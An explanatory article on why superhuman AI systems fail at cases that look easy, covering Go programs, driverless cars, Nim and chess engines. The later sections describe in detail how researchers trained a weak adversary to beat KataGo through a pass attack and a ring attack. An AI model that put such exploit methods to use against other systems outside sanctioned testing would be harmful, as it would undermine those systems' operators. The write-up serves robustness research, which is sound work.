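# Why AI systems fail at problems that look easy to people: Go programs and self-driving cars

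## How Go programs and driverless cars work, and what makes a problem look easy

AI systems can outperform people at a task on average and still fail at cases that people find easy. Some of the best-documented examples come from programs that play the board game Go and from driverless cars.

KataGo, a free Go program stronger than any professional player, misjudges positions in which a group of stones forms a ring around other stones. Researchers trained a far weaker program only to beat KataGo. It wins by exploiting this weakness, and an amateur can learn to do the same. The driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, have driven many millions of miles but have passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Some did so after Waymo had changed its software to prevent it.

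### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. Stones don't move once played, but they can be captured and removed. Each player tries to surround more of the board than the other. Under the rules in the British Go Association's *How to Play*, a player scores one point for each empty intersection they surround and one for each stone they capture. Programs commonly use a variant that counts every intersection a player occupies or surrounds, and White gets about seven points to make up for moving second.

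Stones of one colour on neighbouring points along the lines form a group (the Association calls it a string). Diagonal neighbours do not connect. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four, a stone on the edge three, and a stone in the corner two. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, however large it is.

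An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. If a black group has only a one-point eye and White has filled every liberty outside, White can play in the eye and capture the group, because the stone takes Black's last liberty. Without the capture, the move would be illegal, since a player may not place a stone that ends up with no liberty. If the black group has two separate one-point eyes, White cannot legally play in either eye. The other eye would still be a liberty for Black, so White's stone would capture nothing and would have no liberty. A group with two eyes is therefore safe for the rest of the game. A group is dead if it cannot make two eyes and is surrounded by living enemy stones.

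Once both players can see that a group is dead, they usually leave it on the board instead of capturing it, and remove it at the end of the game. Much of the skill in Go is therefore judging which groups are dead long before they are removed, and a program has to make the same judgement whenever it estimates who is ahead.

Often two opposing groups cut each other off and neither has two eyes. Each side then fills the other's liberties, one per turn, and the group that runs out first is captured. In the simplest races, players can tell who will win by counting liberties. If each group has four, the player to move wins, but a group with five beats a group with four even if the other side moves first. A ring group can also get into such a race, and its liberties include the empty points next to it both inside and outside the ring.

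Counting is not always this simple. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited interview, KataGo's creator lists some complications: liberties that both groups share, eyes that are worth different numbers of liberties depending on their size, and fights among three or four groups at once. Some races end in a stalemate called seki, in which neither player can safely make the next move.

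### The AlphaZero loop

Go has far too many continuations for a program to try them all. DeepMind's AlphaGo handled this with neural networks that first learned from the moves of human experts, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) then described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and was given only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a general version of the method applied to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. KataGo works in broadly the same way.

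A neural network takes a board position as input, proposes moves and estimates who will win. A search uses the network to find better moves than the network proposes by itself. The program plays games against itself using that search, retrains the network on those games, and repeats the process.

The network has two outputs. One, usually called the policy network, gives every move a probability. The other, called the value network, gives a single number that estimates who will win. The names come from the first AlphaGo, which used two separate networks. AlphaGo Zero combines them into one.

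The search keeps a tree of positions in memory, with the current position as its root. Starting from the root, the program follows one move after another until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position once, and the program updates the running averages of all the moves on the way to it. One such pass is a visit. AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 of them for each move of its training games, which took about 0.4 seconds. At every branching on the way down, the program takes the move for which this sum is highest:

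Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the estimated value of the move: the average of the network's estimates for all positions examined so far beyond it.
- P is the probability that the policy network gave to the move.
- N is the number of visits to the position in which the choice arises.
- n is the number of those visits that continued with this move.
- c is a constant that the programmers tune. A larger c makes the search spread more widely.

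Cazenave (2024), in *Monte Carlo Search Algorithms Discovering Monte Carlo Tree Search Exploration Terms*, calls this rule, PUCT, the current standard. Its second term is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had few visits. Each further visit to a move raises n and shrinks the bonus, so in the long run the program chooses moves by their estimated value.

An example with invented numbers shows how strongly the network's first guess affects which moves the search examines. Let c be 1, and let values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. After 100 visits, √N is 10. A move with P = 0.6, Q = 0.52 and 79 visits has a total of 0.52 + 6/80, or 0.595. A move with P = 0.05, Q = 0.40 and 4 visits has a total of only 0.40 + 0.5/5, or 0.50, so the search prefers the first move. A third move has P = 0.001 and no visits. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, notes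 that AlphaZero gives an unvisited move the value of a lost game, which is 0 here, so this move's total is 0.001 · √N. If the best alternative stays at about 0.5, the search will first try the third move after some 250,000 visits. KataGo gives unvisited moves a higher starting value, so it would try this one sooner, but the low first guess would still delay it.

Search makes a Go program much stronger. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero with and without search on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Without search, the network always played the move it rated most probable and reached 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185.

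This help is limited, though, because Q is an average of the network's own estimates. Averaging and looking further ahead will correct much of the error if the estimates are too high for some positions and too low for others. But if the network mistakes a dying group for a living one in every position along a branch, the average contains the same mistake, and the search reveals it only by reaching the moves that show the group is dead.

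The self-play games record, for each position, how the search divided its visits among the moves and who won in the end. Retraining pulls the network's two outputs towards these two facts. In symbols, it makes the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

as small as possible, together with a small penalty on large network weights. Here z is the actual result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v the network's estimate of it, π the share of visits that a move received, p the probability that the network had given to that move, and the sum runs over all moves. The new network makes the next search stronger, the stronger search produces better games, and so on round.

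In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. During training, a new network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against it. To vary the games, the program chose its first 30 moves partly at random and added noise to the move probabilities at the root of its search tree. This widened the range of positions somewhat, but the range still centred on the program's usual play.

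The two outputs also learn from very different amounts of information. Wu points out that the policy gets a detailed target at every move, while the estimate of the winner gets one bit per game. If a program loses because stones it had rated as safe were captured, that bit does not identify them. KataGo therefore also learns to predict which player will own each point on the board at the end of the game. With this and other improvements, it probably reached professional level after a week of training on about 30 graphics processors. Its code is public, so anyone can study it or try to beat it.

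The training method carried over from Go to chess and shogi, but Silver and colleagues trained a new network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game programs, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Inside an automated driving system

The rules of Go determine the exact result of every move, so a program can try out millions of games at no risk. A car cannot be trained in quite the same way, because no comparable rules determine what happens when it pulls out in front of a cyclist. Developers rely instead on recorded driving, test drives, and simulators that imitate traffic with limited accuracy. An automated driving system is hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human ready to take over. It typically divides the work into stages.

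A driverless car first uses sensors to detect its surroundings. Cameras supply colour and detail. Radar measures distance and speed and works well in fog and darkness. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Companies differ in which of these they use. Many also give the car a detailed map, made in advance, of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, and the car locates itself by matching its sensor readings to the map.

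Next, neural networks detect and classify the objects in the sensor data, giving each a position, a size and a label such as pedestrian, lorry or traffic cone. The system then predicts how each road user will move over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths, each with a probability. Based on these predictions, a planner chooses a path and speed for the car to avoid collisions, obey traffic law and make progress along its route. Control software converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration many times a second.

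A stopped school bus tests nearly all of this. The system has to detect a large vehicle, label it as a school bus, and recognise that its red lights are flashing or its stop sign is out. It has to keep track of this while other traffic blocks the view, then apply a rule that applies to hardly any other vehicle. A mistake at an early stage affects the later ones. If the vehicle is labelled only as a "bus", the car can drive past even though the planner works correctly. Some newer designs merge several stages into one large network that goes from sensor data almost directly to a path. The network still has to do the same tasks, but engineers have more trouble finding which one went wrong.

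Driverless fleets also have remote assistance. When the software cannot determine what to do, for instance at a road closure where a police officer is signalling by hand, it can send a request to a person in an operations centre, who looks through the cameras and answers a question or suggests a route. This person usually does not steer, and the car remains responsible for avoiding collisions. Remote assistance also depends on the software detecting that it has a problem, so a car that mislabels a school bus with high confidence would not request help.

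Operators limit driverless systems to an operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds and weather conditions in which the system is permitted to drive. Driver-assistance systems also steer and brake, but a human must watch the road and remains responsible throughout. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is a driver-assistance system, as the word "Supervised" indicates. The difference matters when reading safety records, because a driver who grabs the wheel in time usually keeps the software's error out of the crash statistics, whereas a driverless car has no driver to intervene.

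### Average case, worst case and the training distribution

Average-case performance is how well a system does on average across the situations it encounters, with each weighted by how often it occurs. Worst-case performance is how well it does in the possible situation it handles worst. If L(x) is the loss in situation x, the average-case loss is the expected value of L over the situations that occur, and the worst-case loss is the largest L over all possible situations.

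A program's average and worst-case performance can differ greatly. A program that misjudges one Go position in a million plays almost perfectly on average, but an opponent who knows how to steer the game into that position beats it every time. Elo ratings come from ordinary tournament games, so they measure average performance. Researchers who call a Go program "superhuman" likewise mean that it is stronger than the best human players in ordinary play, and the term doesn't describe its worst-case performance.

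Driverless cars seldom face an opponent in this sense, but they drive enough miles to meet rare situations regularly. A fleet that covers two million miles a week will encounter a once-in-a-million-miles situation about twice a week. There are also very many kinds of rare situation, so together they are common. Engineers call this the long tail.

A system's weakness on rare inputs has a lot to do with its training distribution, which is the set of situations it learned from and how often each occurred. Retraining in the AlphaZero loop reduces the average error over the positions in the data. An error on a kind of position that makes up a millionth of the data adds almost nothing to that average, so retraining does little to correct it. Errors on situations missing from the data don't affect the average at all, so in those situations the system does whatever its rules for other situations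 happen to produce. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an extreme example in *The Universal Robot*. A medical diagnosis program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it contains no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

The problem is older than neural networks. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, reported that factory customers sent back mobile robots that got stuck in corners or fell down stairs after a month without a fault, because they wanted six months between mishaps. Some robots did work for years without a fault after engineers fixed their failures one by one, starting with the most frequent. But they did so only on routes laid out in advance, and a shifted marker or a blocked corridor could still confuse them. Moravec compared them to moths, which navigated well by the moon until streetlights began to trap them.

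### Moravec's paradox

A task can be easy for people but hard for computers, or the reverse, an observation named after Moravec. People tend to overlook this and assume that a machine that can do something hard can also do something easy. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec judged computers to be about level with humans in narrow areas of rational thought, such as chess or proving theorems, but a million times less capable at perception and at controlling movement in the real world.

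*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* argues that seeing feels effortless because evolution gave us so much neural machinery for it. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years competing to find food and escape danger, and the paper calls us "veteran overachievers at perception and navigation". Written arithmetic is a recent skill, and we are very bad at it. We use tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. If someone could rewire the same brain as 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would outperform the early computers by a factor of a million.

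He also estimated the brain's computing power, starting with the retina, which makes detections in a million regions of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs a few hundred instructions to make one comparable detection, so the retina alone does the work of more than 1,000 million instructions per second. Scaling up from that small patch of tissue to a 1,500-gram brain, he estimated roughly 100 trillion instructions per second, though he admitted the extrapolation was risky. Personal computers in 1999 had about a millionth of this power, and he expected two or three decades of progress to close the gap.

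He was not far off about raw speed. A single data-centre graphics chip now performs more than 100 trillion simple operations per second, and programs routinely label photographs and transcribe speech. His argument therefore explains why robots were so poor in 1980 better than it explains why KataGo misreads a ring group today. KataGo has enough computing power, and counting liberties is not an ancient skill that evolution built into human vision. The more general of his two points still holds: how hard a task feels to a person is poor evidence of how hard it is for a machine that acquired its abilities differently.

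A ladder in Go is a chase in which one player threatens to capture on every move and the other keeps extending, in a zigzag that can cross the whole board. Ladders are among the first things human beginners learn. Starting with just the rules, AlphaGo Zero learned opening play, endgame technique and the life and death of groups. Silver and colleagues were surprised that it mastered ladders only much later in training.

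Whether a problem looks easy depends on the experience people bring to it. Anyone who has played Go for a few months can follow a ladder, and anyone with a driving licence knows what to do behind a school bus with its red lights flashing. Both draw on years of seeing, moving and being told things, and they seldom notice how much of that experience they are using.

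## Simple positions that strong game programs misjudge

Strong game programs misjudge some positions because the search gives almost no visits to the move that matters, as in AlphaGo's one loss to Lee Sedol. They misjudge others, such as ladders in Go, because the result depends on a long forced sequence that a network can't evaluate in a single pass. Some games, such as Nim, also have an exact rule for winning that programs don't learn from self-play, because no part of a position gives a clue to it.

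### Lee Sedol's move 78

AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee in Seoul in March 2016, losing only the fourth. Playing White in that game, Lee took territory early, let AlphaGo build a large area of influence, and then invaded it. On move 78 he placed an unexpected stone in the middle of the board, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, a running account of the match by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), records that AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

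WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reported Hassabis's tweet that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well until move 87. He then explained that he meant only the output of the value network. Its estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning was about 70 per cent at move 79 and "dived" at move 87.

Google wrote after the match that move 78 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo had first learned from expert games, so the figure roughly estimates how often a strong human would choose that move.

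The search formula shows how long such a low probability can keep the search from trying a move. For a move without any visits, the bonus is c · P · √N. Let c be 1.5 and P be 0.0001, and suppose the search has visited the position 10,000 times. √N is then 100 and the bonus is 0.015. If the move starts with a value 0.1 below that of the best alternative, the bonus has to grow to about 0.1 before the search tries the move even once:

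√N = 0.1 / (1.5 × 0.0001) ≈ 667, so N ≈ 444,000

For the second visit, n is 1, so √N must double and N must quadruple, to about 1.8 million. By the same arithmetic, the tenth visit comes when N is about 44 million.

Only the probability in this example comes from DeepMind. The other numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the small bonus of the alternative move. A single visit can be enough to make the search return to a move if the value network rates the new position highly. But if the value network also gives that position a low value, the estimate stays low and the search keeps neglecting the move. Only visits to the exact position in which Lee would make his choice count, and while AlphaGo was choosing move 77, its search was dividing its visits between that position and many others.

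This explains why AlphaGo did not prepare for move 78, but it doesn't fully explain the bad reply at move 79. Lee had already played his stone by then, so the search no longer had to find that move. The value network still gave AlphaGo a 70 per cent chance of winning, so either the network misjudged the new position or the search was neglecting some later move, as it had neglected move 78.

AlphaGo had a correct reply, according to Michael Redmond, a professional player who commentated on the match in English. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that he went over the game carefully and became convinced that the "brilliant" move didn't work. Members of the DeepMind team were still trying to understand AlphaGo's mistake the next day. Three months later, Aja Huang of DeepMind reportedly told an audience in Leiden that AlphaGo now found the correct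 answer in the same position. The source for this is a forum post, *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, by wineandgolover, who was not at the talk.

Nobody outside DeepMind could check, because the company never released AlphaGo. It did not release AlphaZero either (Zhou and Riis, 2022, *Impartial Games*), but volunteers have built public programs on the same principles: Leela Zero and KataGo for Go, and Leela Chess Zero for chess. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) targeted KataGo because it was the most capable Go program available to the public. Researchers have therefore demonstrated the later weaknesses in programs with AlphaGo's general design, not in AlphaGo itself.

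### Ladders

In a ladder, each of White's moves leaves the black group with a single liberty, and each time Black extends, the group gets back to only two. The chase runs diagonally to the edge of the board, where Black has no room left to extend and loses the whole group.

The exception is a ladder with a black stone already in its path. The fleeing group connects to that stone, gains liberties and escapes. White is then left with many badly placed stones, and Black can often threaten two of them with one move, so a player who misreads a ladder can lose the game immediately.

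Beginners read ladders easily because neither side has any real choice. The same few moves repeat, so a player can read a ladder of any length by checking whether there is a stone on the diagonal.

A neural network has more trouble with ladders. AlphaGo Zero's network had a fixed number of layers, and each layer combined information only from neighbouring points. Information about a stone in the far corner had to pass through many layers before it could affect the estimate at the point where the ladder starts. That one stone can reverse the result even if the rest of the board is the same, so resemblance to earlier positions is a poor guide.

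Search can help, but a ladder that starts near a corner and runs to the opposite side takes about 56 moves, 28 by each player. Each visit adds one position to the tree, so the search needs at least 56 visits to reach the end of the ladder, and far more if it also explores alternatives at each step. It can follow the ladder with few extra visits only if the policy network already gives the ladder moves high probabilities, which the network has not learned to do early in training.

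AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders late in its training. Similarly, ELF OpenGo, a public reimplementation of AlphaZero by Facebook researchers, still made mistakes in ladders late in its training. A larger search reduced the mistakes but did not remove them.

Wu solved the problem for KataGo with hand-written code that plays out the possible ladders. The code marks the stones that a ladder would capture and the points where a move would catch enemy stones in a ladder. KataGo's network receives these marks as extra inputs alongside the board. It also receives marks for groups with one, two or three liberties, but must compute larger numbers from the board. KataGo's skill at ladders is therefore weak evidence about what a network can learn from self-play alone. The fix was possible only because Go players already knew about the problem and could write down an exact procedure for solving it.

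### Nim

Nim is a much simpler game than Go. Players take turns choosing one of several heaps and removing one or more counters from it. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

The mathematician Charles Bouton published a complete strategy in 1901. It starts by writing the size of each heap in binary, as a sum of fours, twos and ones (and eights and so on for larger heaps). With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, this gives:

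| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s in the column | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If every column contains an even number of 1s, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, the player to move can win by making every column even. Here only the twos column is odd. Of the 12 legal moves, the only one that wins is taking two counters from the heap of 3, which leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5 and makes every column even.

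Mathematicians call this way of combining numbers, which is binary addition without carrying, exclusive-or or the nim-sum. The strategy works because each move changes exactly one heap. If every column has an even number of 1s, any move makes at least one column odd. If some columns are odd, the player can choose a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and reduce it to the size that makes every column even. A player who does this on every turn will take the last counter, because the opponent always leaves at least one odd column and an empty table has none.

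Most people could learn the rule in a few minutes, though few would discover it on their own. Zhou and Riis tested whether an AlphaZero-style program could learn it through self-play. In their standard set-up, the heaps start with 1, 3, 5, 7 counters and so on. Five such heaps allow 3,840 possible positions, seven allow 645,120, and ten allow about 3.7 billion.

The program played well on very small boards but got much worse as the number of heaps rose. Zhou and Riis put its limit at fewer than 10 heaps, though they would have expected a capable learner to manage 50 or more. On larger boards, the policy network did no better than chance at picking good moves, and the value network did no better than chance at picking the winner. Changing the training settings hardly helped.

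The reason is easiest to see when every heap has just one counter. The player to move then wins if the number of heaps is odd and loses if it is even. Now suppose a cloth covers one spot on the table, which may or may not hold a counter. Seeing the other heaps, even 49 of them, then gives a player no information about who is winning. In Go or chess, a player who can see most of the board can usually make a decent guess.

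A network learns through many small adjustments, each making its answers slightly better on the training data. This works well when a crude rule is right 60 per cent of the time and a refinement of it is right 70 per cent of the time. When the answer depends on odd and even numbers, the network has no crude rule to refine, because a rule that leaves out a single heap is no better than guessing.

Self-play makes the problem worse because the early games are close to random. The player with a winning position often loses, and the network then trains on a wrong answer. In earlier experiments, Zhou and Riis found that when a modest share of the training answers were wrong, a network did no better than guessing at whether a moderately long string contained an odd number of 1s. Search can supply correct answers near the end of a game, where it can try every continuation. On a small board the end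 is never far away, so the AlphaZero loop gets started and the network can memorise the most common positions. On a large board the search depends on the network's random estimates, so neither improves the other.

The difficulty is in learning the rule, not storing it. Researchers have built networks with hand-chosen weights that tell odd from even perfectly, and any programmer can write Bouton's strategy in a few lines. A larger training run might raise the limit that Zhou and Riis found by some heaps. But the number of positions grows so fast that memorising them soon becomes impractical, and a program that hasn't found the rule has little else to rely on.

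The result extends beyond Nim. Sprague and Grundy proved that if a finite game always gives both players the same moves, and whoever moves last wins, then every position in it is equivalent to a single Nim heap. Go is not such a game, and most Go positions offer the partial clues that Nim lacks. Capturing races are a partial exception, since one extra liberty can decide which of two large groups dies.

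Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of skill. A champion can win from the start of the game, while an expert finds a correct move in any legal position. A champion can avoid positions it misjudges unless an opponent forces it into one.

### Fortresses and rotated positions in chess

Chess engines have related problems. Leela Chess Zero closely follows AlphaZero's design. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, instead searches systematically through sequences of moves up to a set depth and evaluates the resulting positions with a small, fast neural network.

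A fortress in chess is a position in which the side with far fewer pieces cannot lose, because the opponent has no way to break through. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose publicised one in 2017 in which White has a king and four pawns against Black's king, queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. Chess engines of the time evaluated the position as an easy win for Black.

The position is a draw. Black's king, queen and rooks are stuck at the side of the board behind interlocking pawns, and none of them can move as long as White leaves the pawns alone. Black can move only the three bishops, which are all on dark squares. Bishops always stay on the same colour, so they can't attack White's pawns, which are all on light squares. White can keep moving the king between light squares, where no black piece can attack it. After 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move,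 White can claim a draw.

A person can prove that Penrose's chess position is a draw with one argument about the colours of the squares, which covers every possible continuation. A search has to go through the continuations, and Black is a queen, two rooks and three bishops ahead in nearly all of them. The bishops have so many moves that Black can put off repeating the position for a long time, so the draw may not appear until the search is close to 100 single moves deep. Modern engines can look up perfect play in precomputed tables, but these cover positions with at most seven pieces, and Penrose's has 17.

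Researchers have also tested engines on pairs of positions that must have the same value. If a chess position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating the board by 180 degrees doesn't change who is winning, because only pawn moves and castling depend on the board's direction. Unlike the fortress test, this test doesn't require knowing the correct value, because if an engine evaluates the two positions differently, at least one evaluation must be wrong.

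*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a study of how language models evaluate chess, describes four consistency checks that Fluri and colleagues ran on the chess engines Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero. An engine's evaluation should stay the same after a forced move, after a rotation or reflection of a position without pawns, and after the two sides swap pieces. It should change little after the engine's own recommended move. Both engines failed all four checks on some positions.

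Méndez and colleagues ran similar tests on Stockfish with more than 40,000 positions and found deviations for every kind of change they tried. Martin and colleagues repeated the work and found the same deviations at the original search depth of ten single moves, but Stockfish became much more consistent with deeper searches. They reported that the deviations disappear for each position once the search is deep enough.

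So Stockfish's inconsistency seems to come mostly from stopping the search early, and it still occurs at shallow depths. When Hu and colleagues used Stockfish 16.1 as their reference, again at a depth of ten, they discarded pairs of equivalent positions whose evaluations differed by more than a set tolerance, which was 0.8 of a pawn for rotated positions. In ordinary use the engine searches much deeper than ten, which corrects most such errors before they affect a move. Searching deeper helps less with a fortress, where nearly every line the engine can reach leads to the same wrong evaluation.

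### KataGo against an exact solver

Nobody knows the perfect move in most Go positions, so a program's mistakes are hard to count. The exceptions are certain endgames in which safe stones have divided the board into small separate regions, and a specialised solver can calculate the exact value of a move in each. If one move is clearly worth more than all the others, the solver can play it without searching the whole board. It can solve puzzles with more than 60 moves left.

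In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to grade KataGo's moves. They started with 22 puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go, in which White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. They also used a version of the same puzzles with clearer boundaries between the regions, 126 positions from perfectly played games that began from nine of these, and 371 positions from reduced versions of one puzzle. The table shows how often the stronger of their two networks chose a winning move.

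| Positions | Number | Network alone | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Puzzles with clearer boundaries | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Reduced versions of one puzzle | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The scores in the last two rows are high partly because the questions are easier. Many of those positions have four to ten winning moves, whereas the harder puzzles have only one or two, and perfect games get simpler as the regions fill up.

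Husna and Müller then raised the number of visits in steps from 100 to 102,400. The weaker network's success rate rose steadily on most positions, though it reached only about 60 per cent on the hard puzzles. The stronger network improved at first and then got worse. In one puzzle, KataGo chose a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one as the search continued. Its estimates for several losing moves were as high as those for the winning ones, so more visits could not reliably separate them.

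Another puzzle has a single winning move. KataGo's search examined it, raised its estimate for a while and then lowered it again. After 25,600 visits, nearly all further visits went to a losing move that the policy network had at first rated as unlikely. The search had looked at the right move but wrongly estimated the value of the positions beyond it, whereas AlphaGo's failure to anticipate move 78 is usually explained by its search overlooking the move. KataGo put White's chance of winning at less than 40 per cent for every move in the position, although White had a certain win.

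KataGo also played matches against the solver, with 500 visits per move. It kept its win in 90.8 per cent of the games from the perfect-game positions and in all the games from the reduced puzzle. Many errors came in long corridors, narrow strips of empty points where the correct moves differ only slightly in value. Husna and Müller found that KataGo had not learned the correct order of these values and often made a simple capture worth slightly less than the correct move.

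Such errors rarely change the result of a normal game. KataGo trains mainly to win, and a program that is ten points ahead can lose a fraction of a point and still win. In the puzzles the margin is half a point, so the same small error loses the game. The puzzles are not easy for people either, and the solver does better because it uses a method that applies only to endgames of this kind. Husna and Müller used an older version of KataGo, so the exact percentages may not hold for the current one.

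Strong programs without neural networks have also fallen short of perfect play. In 2002 Romein and Bal solved Awari, an African board game in which players move seeds between pits. They then checked the moves of the two top programs, Marvin and Softwari, against the solution. Marvin had chosen a correct move in only 82 per cent of cases and Softwari in 87 per cent, although people had assumed that both were almost flawless.

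## How a weak program learned to beat a superhuman one at Go

Exact solvers reveal KataGo's mistakes only in special endgames. To find mistakes in whole games, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). They found two ways to win. The first gets KataGo to end the game too early and works only under the rules computers use to score Go. The second captures a group of stones that forms a ring, and also wins under human rules.

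### Training against a fixed opponent

The researchers call KataGo the victim and the new program the adversary. The victim was a finished KataGo network that was not trained further on the games it lost. The researchers could give it any position and see its output, but they did not use its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this much access.

The adversary learned through a modified version of AlphaZero's training loop. It played against KataGo instead of itself, and it trained only on positions where it was about to move. Also training on KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

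The researchers also changed the adversary's search. In self-play, a program's search chooses the opponent's moves the same way it chooses the program's own. When the adversary's search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it instead runs KataGo's network and picks a reply at random according to the resulting probabilities.

This lets the search find moves that are bad in general but good against KataGo. Suppose a move sets a trap that wins if the opponent ignores it and loses if the opponent defends. A normal search that finds the defence rates the move as close to a loss. But if KataGo's network gives a 95 per cent probability to ignoring the trap, the adversary's search estimates a winning chance of about 95 per cent.

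These predictions are accurate only for KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues also tried running a full KataGo search at each of these points, but that multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo makes, so they used it only in some tests.

The adversary started with random weights, and its network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network. A beginner that plays a top program loses practically every game, so it learns almost nothing from the results. The adversary could still learn from lost games because it kept KataGo's extra training targets, such as which player owns each point at the end of the game.

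The adversary also began with weaker opponents. KataGo's developers publish networks from every stage of its training, and the adversary moved on to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. For the second attack, the researchers then also let the strongest network search, raising its visits step by step to 131,072 per move.

### The pass attack

The first adversary trained only against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo's strongest network. Its training took the equivalent of about 20 days on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor. The researchers estimate that KataGo's training took at least 15,881 such days, so the adversary used 0.13 per cent as much computing.

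*Pass attack*, a page on the study's website, describes how the adversary takes one corner and lets KataGo surround nearly everything else. The adversary then places weak stones inside KataGo's area. KataGo passes before capturing them, the adversary passes too, and two passes in a row end the game.

Human players would remove the adversary's weak stones in KataGo's area as dead, so KataGo would win easily. The study used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply without estimating which stones are dead. Each player scores their own stones plus every empty region that touches only their colour. The adversary's corner contains no KataGo stones, so the adversary scores it. The empty points in KataGo's much larger area touch stones of both colours, so neither player scores them.

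KataGo's estimates in these games were badly wrong. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost in 247. After its last move it always put its chance of winning above 99.5 per cent. On average it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was about to lose by 86.

Some Go players dismissed the result as a technicality. In a Reddit discussion of the study, Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, argued that the attack exploited the documentation and implementation of the rules more than the program. On LessWrong, one user argued that KataGo was playing as its human users would want, since people find it annoying when an opponent refuses to stop playing.

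Adam Gleave, one of the study's two lead authors, replied on Reddit that the team had used KataGo's own scoring code unchanged. That code removes enemy stones only from territory that would stay safe even if its owner passed on every turn, and KataGo's large area did not qualify. Wang and colleagues add that KataGo had trained under these rules at least as often as under any others, and that its network receives the rules as an input. The team had also switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass earlier against people. Pelrine agreed that there was probably "something more than just an exploit against the rules" and later joined the team.

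So the network did make an error under rules it had trained on, but the error hardly matters in practice because a little search removes it. When KataGo used eight visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15 per cent. An adversary that simulated KataGo's search in full won 88 per cent of games at eight visits, but only 8 per cent at 16. The workshop version of the study, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), had reported winning more than half the games against KataGo with nearly superhuman search. The lower figures come from later tests with settings closer to those of real matches.

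The researchers then blocked the attack with a patch that let KataGo pass only when it had no legal move left outside its own completely safe territory. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, which was otherwise about as strong as before.

The patch also introduced a weakness. In the stalemate called seki, a player needs to be able to pass, but the patched program had to keep playing and lose its stones. Another adversary learned to set up these positions, though it lost to the unpatched KataGo.

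### The ring attack

Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to build a large group with few liberties and then captured the group. From about 270 million steps it relied mostly on ring groups, and it did not win consistently against KataGo with search until close to 500 million.

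Pelrine analysed a typical game in *Game analysis*, another page on the study's website. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary, playing White, made poor moves from the start. By move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 per cent, and Pelrine wrote that a strong human in its place would also have had a large advantage.

At move 20 White began to build a small group in one quarter of the board. Any strong player would have called the group dead. Elsewhere White mostly played near the edges, leaving the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspected this helped White later, because KataGo was so strong in the centre that it often ignored White's moves there.

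At move 74, White started to use the "dead" stones. Over more than 100 moves, White got KataGo to form a connected ring of stones in the top left and surrounded it from the outside. This cut the ring off from KataGo's other stones, with White's small group inside it.

KataGo could still have saved the ring at move 189 and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move. KataGo played elsewhere, and after that the ring could not escape. The game lasted another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

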